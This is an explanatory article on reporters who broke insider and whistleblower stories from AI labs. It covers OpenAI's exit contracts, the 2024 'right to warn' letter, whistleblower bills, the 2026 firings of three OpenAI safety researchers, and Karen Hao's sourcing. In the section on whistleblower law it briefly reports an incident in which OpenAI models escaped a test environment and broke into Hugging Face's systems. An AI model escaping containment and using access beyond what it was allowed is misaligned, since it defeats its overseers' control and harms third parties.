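# Reporters who broke insider and whistleblower stories from AI labs

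## Exit contracts leaked to Kelsey Piper at Vox

An AI lab, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta's AI division, is a company or part of one that develops advanced AI models. Labs test their models, handle accidents and argue about safety mostly in private, and each decides what to publish. Much of what outsiders know therefore comes from insiders, meaning current and former employees with first-hand knowledge of a company. Some insiders are whistleblowers, who tell an authority or the public about conduct they believe is unlawful, dangerous or deceptive.

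Just after OpenAI dismissed three employees, Nolan (2026) argued in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI labs alone decide, for now, what the public learns about their safety incidents. Huo (2026) reported in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* that the three say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety, while the company says they mishandled sensitive information.

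Four reporters have used insiders' accounts to write some of the best-known stories about AI companies. Kelsey Piper, then at Vox, obtained the contracts OpenAI gave departing staff. Kevin Roose of The New York Times reported on the "right to warn" letter of June 2024, in which current and former lab employees asked for more freedom to speak about risks. Karen Hao drew on hundreds of interviews for *Empire of AI*, her 2025 book about OpenAI. Jeff Horwitz published internal Meta documents, first at The Wall Street Journal and later at Reuters. Piper's story comes first because the contracts affected whether former OpenAI staff could safely talk to any reporter.

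### Silence and equity

A non-disclosure agreement forbids revealing confidential information. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticising a company, even with facts that are not confidential. If a former researcher tells a newspaper that a model failed an internal test, a non-disclosure agreement covers the disclosure because the result is confidential. If the same researcher calls the lab's public safety plan weak, that reveals nothing confidential, so only a non-disparagement agreement would forbid it.

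OpenAI's contracts had leverage over staff because of equity, an ownership stake that technology companies give employees as part of their pay. Employees earn it gradually, and vested equity is the portion they have already earned and would normally keep after leaving. In the podcast interview *Reporting on tech with Kelsey Piper*, the software writer Patrick McKenzie described a common schedule in which employees earn nothing for the first year, then a quarter of the grant at once, then the rest monthly over three years. McKenzie added that people in the industry think of vested equity as close to salary already in their bank account.

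At the time, OpenAI gave its staff a form of equity called profit participation units, which they could not sell freely. Piper told McKenzie that in practice they could turn the units into cash only through tender offers, which are sales a private company arranges so that current and former staff can sell their equity. She said OpenAI held these irregularly and barred people from sharing the details.

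### What leavers had to sign

The equity terms that staff accepted on joining required them to sign a "general release" when they left. In a general release, a departing employee ordinarily gives up legal claims against the employer, so few people would expect the term to include a promise never to criticise the company.

The release that OpenAI gave departing employees went much further. Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, reported that it barred them from criticising the company for life, and that even acknowledging the agreement would violate it. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post of May 30, 2024, quotes the liability clause, which would make a former employee who broke the agreement liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur", with no upper limit.

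The incorporation documents of the holding company that handled OpenAI's equity gave departing employees 60 days to sign or lose their vested units. But Piper's second article for Vox described two cases in which the exit papers expired after seven days. When one of these employees asked for another week, a company representative insisted on a signature within seven days. The other asked for two more weeks to review the papers and was told, "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity."

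One former employee declined to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then dropped its threat to cancel his units and threatened instead to exclude him from future tender offers if he didn't sign. He would still own the units but have nowhere to sell them. The incorporation documents supported both threats. They let the company reduce to zero the vested equity of anyone it dismissed, and they gave it complete discretion over who could take part in a tender offer.

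For example, a hypothetical departing employee might have $300,000 in savings and vested units worth $2 million at the price of the last tender offer.

- If she signs, she keeps the $2 million and can sell at the next tender offer. She may never criticise OpenAI, or explain why she does not.
- If she refuses under the original terms, the units disappear after 60 days. Her freedom to speak has cost her $2 million, or 87% of everything she owned.
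- If she refuses under the tender-offer threat, she keeps units that she cannot sell. Suppose she sees one chance in four of ever selling them some other way at the same price. They are then worth $500,000 to her in expectation, and refusing has cost her $1.5 million.

In an ordinary severance deal, by contrast, an employer offers $75,000 in extra pay for the same silence. If she turns that down, she gives up $75,000 she never had. Piper made much the same comparison to McKenzie, saying that highly paid AI staff might well have refused severance money but felt very differently about millions of dollars they had already earned.

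Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, faced this choice and refused to sign. He had quit because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that is generally smarter than humans. In a LessWrong thread where the user simeon_c proposed compensating him, Kokotajlo wrote that the equity he was giving up was at least about 85% of his family's net worth. He confirmed that this meant the family had $15 left for every $85 given up. He was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted on joining, but he had kept the right to criticise the company. He wrote that he was not yet sure what he would want to say.

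### How Piper got the documents

Piper had covered OpenAI since 2018 and heard rumours of a restrictive exit agreement years before she could report on it. The rumours were hard to confirm because anyone who had signed the agreement would break it by confirming it existed.

In mid-May 2024 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike resigned. They had led the superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems far more capable than people. Leike's first public explanation was just "I resigned." Other former staff stayed quiet too, and outsiders began to speculate about secret projects and forced departures. Piper looked into why they were silent, and only then learned that OpenAI was using vested equity to get departing staff to sign the exit contracts, which she told McKenzie she found shocking.

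She could prove it because a few departing employees had taken care to keep the discussion in writing. When OpenAI suggested talking about the agreement by phone, they replied that they preferred email. They listed the clauses they objected to and offered to sign at once if the company removed them. The resulting emails recorded the company's side of the argument, including its repeated suggestions to move the discussion to the phone.

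Piper eventually received hundreds of pages of documents. She consulted four experts in employment and labour law, one of whom, the California attorney Chambord Benton-Hayes, called a threat to claw back vested equity "egregious and unusual". The revised exit documents led Piper to the incorporation document that OpenAI had cited as the source of its authority. It had three signatures, all by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had signed on April 10, 2023. Piper found them on a Sunday night and messaged her boss to ask for a call.

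The evidence is unusually strong for a leak. A contract does not depend on anyone's memory, Vox reproduced the key documents, and OpenAI apologised for the clauses and did not dispute the papers. The account of pressure tactics rests on less evidence, with two cases for the seven-day deadline and one man's documents for the tender-offer threat. Nobody outside the company knows how many other departing employees were treated the same way.

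The reporting involved two possible conflicts of interest. Piper told McKenzie that grants funded her section at Vox, Future Perfect, and that effective altruism had inspired the blog that got her the job. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find ways to do the most good, and many of its members worry about AI.) Vox also had a corporate interest, which could have favored OpenAI. On May 29, 2024, a week after the second article, its parent company Vox Media announced a licensing deal with OpenAI, and Vox has since disclosed the partnership in its coverage of OpenAI. Neither interest changes the wording of the contracts. Piper left Vox in 2025 and now writes for The Argument, an online magazine founded by the journalist Jerusalem Demsas.

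### May 17 to 23, 2024

OpenAI had not answered Piper's questions when her first article appeared on Friday, May 17. Afterwards, a spokesperson sent a statement saying that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. People close to the company told Piper they understood this to be a change of policy. When she asked the spokesperson whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

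Altman posted an apology on Saturday. He acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, repeated that OpenAI had never used it, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." He said his team had been fixing the paperwork for about a month and that any former employee who was worried could contact him.

Piper published her second article, with the documents, on Wednesday, May 22. Altman, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon and chief operating officer Brad Lightcap took questions about the contracts at a staff meeting that day, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). That evening Vox added a fuller statement from OpenAI, which said it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and releasing former employees from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement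 provision was mutual".

On Thursday OpenAI sent the release to former employees, completing a reversal that had taken six days. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) quotes the message, in which OpenAI promised that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not the recipient had signed. On those terms Kokotajlo would keep his equity after all.

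### Who got released

The exception for mutual agreements applied when OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the departing employee. Senior people are the most likely to have negotiated such terms. Piper later wrote that the exception covered Sutskever and probably the former OpenAI staff who lead Anthropic.

Bloomberg had described the people released as "a majority" of past employees, and some observers wondered about the others. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed the agreements. A week after the message, only five had publicly confirmed their release. Some of the rest worked in AI policy or on safety evaluations, where they might have to judge OpenAI. The post asked former employees who were free to speak to say so publicly, so that silence from the others could be a sign that they were still bound.

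Piper replied in public comments that she was "quite confident" OpenAI had widely retracted the contract. About half a dozen former employees who had talked to her before the release later told her they were free of the contract, and many others had since confirmed this. Apart from people with mutual agreements, she knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received a message releasing them. People who had signed earlier did not always get a message, but could get a release by writing to the company's HR department. One critic objected that anyone still under the agreement could not say so.

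The objection is logically correct, but Piper's evidence is better than a count of public announcements. Her half-dozen sources had come to her before the release, so OpenAI had no obvious way to single them out for good treatment. The silence also has a mundane explanation. In a comment under the *Canaries* post, one former employee described getting the email, then realising that the ban on mentioning the agreement still seemed to apply. This person asked human resources for permission to speak and received it. Others may not have bothered.

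It is less clear whether the releases would hold up legally. Some of the emails released people outright, while others said only that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the agreement. Another former employee pointed out that the contract allowed changes only in writing signed by both parties. When the second article came out, OpenAI had also not promised to stop excluding people from tender offers. A spokesperson told Vox only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", which did not address whether they could be excluded.

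The ordinary duty of confidentiality remained in place throughout. The same former employee thought it held back safety criticism more than the non-disparagement clause did, because the most important criticisms tend to be based on things people saw at work.

### What Altman knew

Altman's claim of ignorance is hard to reconcile with the company's documents. He signed incorporation documents containing several passages that let the company take back vested equity or block its sale. Kwon and Diane Yoon, then vice president of people, signed a separation letter that set out the 60-day condition in plain language. Lightcap signed the non-disclosure agreement. In an internal message leaked to Vox, Kwon wrote that the provision dated to 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier. Yet one of the exit agreements that Piper published, also signed by Lightcap, is dated April 29, 2024.

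The signatures show that Altman had every opportunity to know about the clauses, but the evidence doesn't prove that he lied. Some chief executives surely sign long, lawyer-drafted documents without reading every clause. When Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into the documents without his knowledge, Kwon replied with an apology that did not address the question.

In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder who accused the company of betraying its nonprofit mission. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) quotes a declaration by one of them, Todor Markov, that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the exit agreements. According to Futurism, Markov was referring to an all-hands meeting, shortly before Vox published the documents, at which Altman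 denied knowing about the clause. The declaration is good evidence that Altman repeated the denial to his staff, but it seems to rely on the same signatures Piper had found for the claim that the denial was false. Markov had moved to Anthropic, a competitor, which is a reason for some caution, but he told Goldman that much of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he would lose money if Musk won.

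When the case came to trial in 2026, Altman's honesty was a recurring issue, as it had been since the board fired him in November 2023. Musk's lawyer listed four former colleagues who, The Mendocino Voice reported, had testified that Altman lied to, misled or deceived them. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman told the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." The jury sided with OpenAI within two hours, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). But the case concerned OpenAI's for-profit business and whether Musk had sued too late, so the verdict does not settle what Altman knew about the exit papers.

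### The SEC complaint and Anthropic's contracts

In June 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers filed a complaint with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of investment markets. Piper's articles had dealt with departing employees and public criticism, while the complaint concerned the right of staff to report wrongdoing to the government, which has clearer legal protection. The Washington Post (2024) broke the story on July 13, after obtaining a seven-page letter about the complaint from the office of Senator Chuck Grassley. The letter alleged that OpenAI had made staff waive their right to federal whistleblower rewards and get the company's consent before disclosing information to federal authorities, and that the non-disparagement clauses had no exemption for reporting securities violations.

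It is unknown how many people were behind the letter. Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* quotes the letter's description of them as "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company's whistleblower policy protected such disclosures and that the company had already removed the non-disparagement terms. The Post could not determine whether the SEC had opened an investigation. Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on August 1 asking for the revised agreements and the number of employees since 2023 who had requested permission to talk to federal authorities.

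Anthropic had a milder version of the same problem. In the summer of 2024, its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote publicly that the company had never tied non-disparagement terms to vested equity. But it had included them by default in its severance agreements, and in some employment contracts outside the United States. It had been removing them since June 1, a little over a week after OpenAI's reversal. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would not enforce the old terms against anyone who raised safety concerns, and that everyone who had signed them was free to say so.

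He also expressed regret that some of the agreements had been "unclear" on whether signers could mention them. A former employee replied that his own agreement explicitly barred him from discussing its existence or terms. McCandlish then clarified that Anthropic was not denying it had offered confidential non-disparagement agreements, and the company fully released the former employee from his. Employees leaving Anthropic had less to lose, since refusing to sign meant forgoing severance pay but did not affect vested equity. But outsiders were no better able to tell whether a former employee was content or contractually barred from criticizing the company.

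## A public letter reported by Kevin Roose at The New York Times

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI labs published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, twelve days after OpenAI released former staff from their exit agreements. Kevin Roose had already spoken to some of the signers, and The New York Times published his article the same day. The NZ Herald also ran it.

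Piper had to obtain documents that OpenAI wanted to keep private and show that they were real. With an open letter, insiders agree on a text and publish it themselves, so readers can check the exact wording without relying on a newspaper. The reporter adds interviews, background and the company's reply. But the letter can contain only what every signer is willing to say and considers safe.

### The thirteen signers

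Roose wrote that the group had rallied "in recent days", and that the resignations of Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike in May had spurred other former OpenAI staff to speak, though neither man signed the letter. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused OpenAI's exit papers, was one of the organisers. Lawrence Lessig, a legal scholar who had earlier advised the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, advised the group for free. Roose did not explain how he had reached the group, but its members wanted coverage. Their web page gave a press contact address, and Kokotajlo spoke to him on the record.

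| Signers | Named | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, current staff | 0 | 4 |
| OpenAI, former staff | 5 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind, current staff | 1 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind, former staff | 1 | 0 |

Roose put the number from OpenAI at nine, while the published letter lists eleven. Two people may have signed late.

No current OpenAI employee signed by name, and Kokotajlo told Roose that they feared retaliation. Readers therefore had to trust the organisers that the anonymous signers existed and worked where the letter said. The well-known AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

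Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who had previously worked at Anthropic, was the only current lab employee to sign the letter by name. In an explanation reproduced in *OpenAI #8* by the blogger thezvi, Nanda said he had nothing he wanted to warn about at either company. He signed because he thought any lab trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) had to earn public trust, and to make clear that the letter was not only about OpenAI.

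### The four demands

The signers argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems and have only weak obligations to tell governments, and none to tell the public. Employees could fill the gap, but confidentiality agreements stop them. Ordinary whistleblower law doesn't help much either, because it mostly protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the signers were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to commit to four things:

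1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. It will set up a "verifiably anonymous process" for raising concerns with its board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation.
3. It will support open criticism, and let current and former staff raise concerns about risk in public, provided that they protect trade secrets.
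4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The signers qualified the last demand. They accepted that employees should use an adequate anonymous process first once one existed, but said employees should be free to go to the public until then.

Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, objected strongly to that demand in a public reply to the signers. He thought whistleblower protection sensible in principle, but said this policy would let safety staff disclose confidential material "at will, based on their own judgement", which could itself be dangerous. He also feared it would endanger an informal bargain in the field. Labs, he wrote, had let their staff talk freely about AI catastrophe on the one condition that they did not disclose confidential information. He would have preferred a narrower right to discuss risks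 without revealing any confidential material.

"At will" overstates the demand as a whole, since the signers put internal channels first. But they also thought no adequate process existed in June 2024, so on their own terms employees could already go public. They did not say who would decide whether a process was adequate or had failed, and in practice it would often be the employee. thezvi, who sympathised with the signers, called the first three demands uncontroversial and the fourth "not obviously a good idea".

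### What Roose's interviews added

In Roose's article, Kokotajlo described events inside OpenAI, while the letter itself describes none at any lab. He joined OpenAI in 2022, and his work there included forecasting AI progress. In an earlier job he had predicted AGI around 2050, but after seeing how fast the technology was improving, he put the chance of AGI by 2027 at 50%. He put the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%.

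In 2023 he told Sam Altman that OpenAI should "pivot to safety" and spend more on guarding against risks. He said that Altman agreed but that little changed. He resigned in April 2024.

His most concrete allegation concerned Microsoft, OpenAI's partner. The two companies had a joint deployment safety board, which was supposed to review new models for major risks before release. Kokotajlo said that in 2022 Microsoft began quietly testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained the then-unreleased GPT-4. He had heard that Microsoft did not get the board's approval first. He also said the board learned of the tests through reports of Bing behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider rollout.

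When the article came out, Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw disputed this, telling Roose that the India tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had approved it. These accounts alone do not settle what Microsoft tested, because Kokotajlo was repeating what he had heard and Shaw was speaking for the accused company.

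In the statement Roose printed, OpenAI did not address the allegation. Its spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". She also said employees could raise concerns in several ways, including an anonymous integrity hotline.

The Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in 2023, and Roose disclosed the lawsuit in the article. Readers who distrusted the paper because of the lawsuit could read the letter themselves, but they had to rely on his reporting for the Bing allegation.

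### Too few specifics?

Casey Newton was disappointed. In *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, published the same day in his technology newsletter Platformer, he wrote that Kokotajlo's "sole specific complaint" in the Times was the Bing test, which Microsoft denied. He also complained that people who sign such letters rarely connect their fears to particular products and decisions, or describe what safe development would look like. He acknowledged that the signers' agreements may have forbidden them to say more.

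The excuse is partly convincing. The signers still had a duty of confidentiality, and the four who worked at OpenAI could also lose their jobs. But the agreements did not silence Kokotajlo completely, since he described a private conversation with Altman and the workings of an internal review board. Outsiders also have no way to test the excuse, because an employee could have signed the same letter with or without knowing something damning.

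Newton's criticism weakens the allegations in the Times more than it weakens the letter. Roose opened his article with the group's charge of "a culture of recklessness and secrecy". Documents Vox had already published supported the charge of secrecy, but the charge of recklessness rested mainly on the opinions of Kokotajlo and another former employee, William Saunders, plus one disputed incident. The letter was a request for protection, so Nanda could sign it without having any allegation to make.

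### The demands in late 2026

**Agreements not to criticise.** The signers got most of what they wanted here when OpenAI and Anthropic changed their contracts in 2024. However, these changes are mostly promises that the companies made under public pressure.

The letter's signers asked for a process that would take employees' concerns to regulators and an independent organisation, with anonymity that employees could verify. This went further than the hotline OpenAI already had when the letter appeared. It also went further than California's SB 53, an AI safety law passed in 2025, which requires large developers to give safety staff an anonymous internal channel.

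OpenAI says it supports open criticism. In October 2026, one of its research leaders wrote in an internal memo, which the company gave to NPR, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed disputed this.

**Protection from retaliation.** The signers asked companies to promise not to retaliate, but most of the activity since has been in legislatures. California's SB 53 gives whistleblowers some protection, but *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) says it covers safety disclosures only where the risk is "catastrophic", meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An employee who learned that a chatbot had reached users without its safety review would struggle to show a risk on that scale. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*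 (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments also narrowed who qualifies.

The strongest federal proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced in May 2025. It would stop employers from punishing staff who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations. Sayidali and colleagues think its main strength is that it also covers a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, whether or not anyone has broken a law. This would address the signers' complaint about ordinary whistleblower law. An employee would only have to reasonably believe that the danger exists, and companies could not use contracts signed in advance to force disputes into private arbitration.

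Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the gap with an incident from July 2026, in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Existing law might not have protected an employee who had seen the danger beforehand and warned a government agency. The federal statute that uses the "substantial and specific danger" standard covers only government workers. Private-sector protections mostly apply to particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most state laws cover only reports of illegal acts.

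The bill has moved slowly and was still in committee in July 2026, according to *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a page on the bill-tracking site PolicySoup. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had tried to speed up the process by proposing nearly identical protections, also covering contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The whistleblower amendment will take effect only if it is in the final text that both chambers pass and the president signs.

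The signers said they needed to warn the public because government oversight was lacking, a problem Congress is also considering. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals before Congress in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Such a regulator would also give worried employees an obvious place to report their concerns.

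The European Union's AI Act extends an existing whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. Here too, protection depends on reporting a violation of law, but the Act regulates far more of what AI companies do than American law did in 2024.

### The dismissals of October 2026

The Wall Street Journal reported on October 1, 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Sinkewicz (2026) writes in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* that, according to the Journal's sources, the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company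 procedures".

Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI and that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. A week after the Journal's story, the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and each gave an account on social media:

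- Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Balesni had been working on an agreement between companies to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He wrote that OpenAI accused him of "speaking too much" to outside safety organisations. He said that he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything, and that senior people knew of the work.
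- Wang wrote that OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She said that she had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, and that when she opened a sensitive message by accident she told the executive within minutes.

All three also denied leaking material for an article in The Information about OpenAI models that are harder to monitor.

OpenAI has not published specifics. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, the company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR. It told NPR that each of the three researchers had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling "went beyond" their work with an outside evaluator, in Huo's paraphrase, which suggests that this work was at least part of the complaint. METR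 declined to comment. The researchers have given far more detail than OpenAI, but it is their own account, and a company can have decent reasons not to publish personnel files. Outsiders cannot yet tell whether the researchers broke a clear rule.

OpenAI had fired a safety researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, on similar grounds in April 2024. He said the official reason was that he had shared a document with outside researchers after removing the confidential parts. According to thezvi's summary of his account, the company also told him he would have received only a warning if he had not sent the board a memo about poor security. OpenAI had not publicly responded to him when thezvi wrote.

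*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Turner, Scorah and Koch, 2026) uses the 2026 dismissals to argue that under voluntary arrangements a company will share what it likes and hide the rest. Days earlier, OpenAI's president had signed a voluntary White House accord that committed AI companies to work with independent evaluators. Turner, Scorah and Koch help AI whistleblowers, and Koch also co-wrote the article on the federal bill, so they are advocates in this dispute. Their argument does not depend on the three researchers being innocent, because staff who cannot tell which conversations with an evaluator could get them fired will probably say less.

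Even a good whistleblower law might not have helped, because such laws protect people who report a danger, and Korbak and Balesni say they were doing ordinary assigned work. They and Wang asked for a simpler remedy, written rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations.

### From thirteen signers to more than a thousand

In July 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, staff at the leading AI companies published another open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Huo reported that more than a thousand people signed it, and Korbak and colleagues put the number from OpenAI at 394. Eleven people from OpenAI had signed the 2024 letter, and only four of them still worked there. Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing the most advanced development so that safety work can catch up. OpenAI dismissed Wang about two months after the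 new letter appeared.

In 2024 the signers asked companies to let employees speak about risk. In 2026 signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. The second request was much larger, but the letter was probably safer to sign because signers didn't have to accuse a particular employer or defend anyone's right to publish confidential information, which was the part of the 2024 letter that Achiam had found intolerable. Their numbers also protected them, since a company can dismiss four employees far more easily than 394.

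## Hundreds of interviews by Karen Hao

Karen Hao interviewed people about OpenAI over several years and compared their accounts. Unlike the signers of the 2024 and 2026 open letters, who agreed on a text and published it, most of her sources have published nothing, so readers mostly have to trust that she compared their accounts well.

### Three days at OpenAI

Hao studied engineering and worked at a Silicon Valley start-up before becoming a reporter at MIT Technology Review. In August 2019 OpenAI let her spend three days at its San Francisco office reporting a profile of the lab. OpenAI had started in 2015 as a nonprofit committed to sharing its research, and had recently set up a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns at 100 times their money.

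OpenAI restricted where Hao could go in the building and warned staff not to speak to her outside approved conversations. "Right off the bat, I started realising that something was not right," she recalled in an interview that Prophecy Update (2026) reposted. She interviewed nearly three dozen people for the profile, including current and former employees, many of whom insisted that she not name them.

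The profile appeared in February 2020. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) highlighted its main finding, that OpenAI's private conduct did not match its publicly stated values. Hao described a company that still advertised its openness but had become secretive, competitive and short of money.

Altman told staff in an email, which Hao later obtained, that the article was clearly bad, though not catastrophic. By her account, he conceded that it was fair to criticise the gap between OpenAI's image and the reality, and proposed to close it by adjusting the company's public messaging. OpenAI then refused to talk to her for three years, but insiders evidently kept talking, since she got the email.

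### The first explanation of Altman's firing

OpenAI's board fired Altman on November 17, 2023, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid". Within days, Hao and Charlie Warzel published "Inside the Chaos at OpenAI" in The Atlantic. They had interviewed ten current and former employees, according to Tech Policy Press.

Hao and Warzel described a conflict that had been building for years. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, pushed for more commercial products, while Ilya Sutskever worried about whether the company still served its nonprofit mission. The release of GPT-4 had also frustrated AI safety staff. The software developer Simon Willison (2023) called the article outstanding and thought it "strongly supports the theory" that the firing came from disagreements about speed and safety.

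Later reporting made that theory look incomplete. The conflict was real, but the executives who went to the board complained mainly about Altman's honesty and how he managed people. Most employees could not have known this in November 2023, because Sutskever and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, had taken their complaints to directors in private. A reporter could interview ten honest employees about the arguments they had seen at work and still not learn of those complaints.

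### How Hao sourced *Empire of AI*

*Empire of AI* came out in May 2025. In its note on sources, Hao counts more than 300 interviews with around 260 people. Over 150 of these interviews were with more than 90 current or former OpenAI executives and employees. The Nation (2025) noted that she also had company memos and Slack messages. OpenAI and Altman chose not to cooperate.

Under the rules Hao sets out in the note, each scene, number and name in the OpenAI story needed support from at least two people, from notes or documents made at the time, or in a few cases from other news reports. She put written messages in quotation marks only if she had a copy or they appeared in a lawsuit, with one exception, which she marks. She reconstructed most spoken dialogue from memories and notes. She or her fact-checkers usually asked people to repeat a remembered quotation in several interviews to see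 if it changed. She warns that naming someone in a scene does not mean that person talked to her.

These rules are demanding for a book of this kind, but they still let quotation marks mean two different things. A quoted email should be word for word, while a quoted spoken line is somebody's best recollection. Asking a person to repeat the line tests whether their memory is stable, but a stable memory can still be wrong.

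### Do other accounts confirm the book?

Hao's best-supported finding is that Sutskever and Murati initiated Altman's firing. The Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey reached the same conclusion in *The Optimist*, a biography of Altman published the same day as Hao's book. Transformer's *Book Review* found that Hao corroborated nearly everything in Hagey's book and often expanded on it. Their agreement is stronger evidence because Altman cooperated with Hagey and had the chance to give her his side.

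Court evidence supports this account. In an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever confirmed that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation in The New Yorker that drew on Sutskever's memos and more than a hundred interviews. *Sam Altman and OpenAI*, a summary of their article, says they also had two hundred pages of notes by Dario Amodei. Amodei left OpenAI and now runs its rival Anthropic, so his notes should be treated with more caution than the memos.

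Hao's reconstructed dialogue can closely match other reporting. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* quotes her Atlantic adaptation of the book, in which Sutskever told directors that Altman was not the guy who should have "the finger on the button for AGI". *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, another summary of the New Yorker article, has "his finger on the button". The wording differs slightly, as one would expect of remembered speech, but the meaning is the same.

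Hao also reports on an attempt to remove the director Helen Toner from the board. According to Hao, Altman told Sutskever that another director, Tasha McCauley, thought Toner should go, but McCauley had said no such thing. When the directors confronted him during the crisis, he replied, "Well, I thought you could have said that. I don't know." Toner had already made the underlying accusation under her own name. Fortune (2024) quotes her as saying that Altman lied to other board members to push her out after she co-published a paper that was kinder to Anthropic's safety work than to OpenAI's. Toner was a party to the dispute, but she could be held to what she said, and her account supports the charge against Altman. Readers have to rely on Hao's sources for the wording of his reply.

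The evidence is weaker for a third finding, about the Bing tests in India that Daniel Kokotajlo described to Kevin Roose. Hao writes that Microsoft gave some users in India GPT-4 without approval from the joint safety board. An independent director heard about it from an employee after a long meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Hao's account matches Kokotajlo's and contradicts the denial Microsoft gave Roose. But Kokotajlo heard the story secondhand, and Hao's sources may have heard it from the same colleagues.

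The same problem affects the better-supported findings. Sutskever testified that most of the screenshots in his memo came from Murati, and he acknowledged knowing some things only secondhand. If a director learned of an incident from the memo and later described it to Hao, Hagey and Farrow, three publications would report it, but Murati might still be the only witness. The findings are more credible because the screenshots predate the public dispute and because a range of people complained, including the four former colleagues whose testimony Musk's lawyer cited at the 2026 trial. Hao said in the interview reposted by Prophecy Update that the trial evidence supported her findings. She has an interest in saying so, but she seems to be right about the firing.

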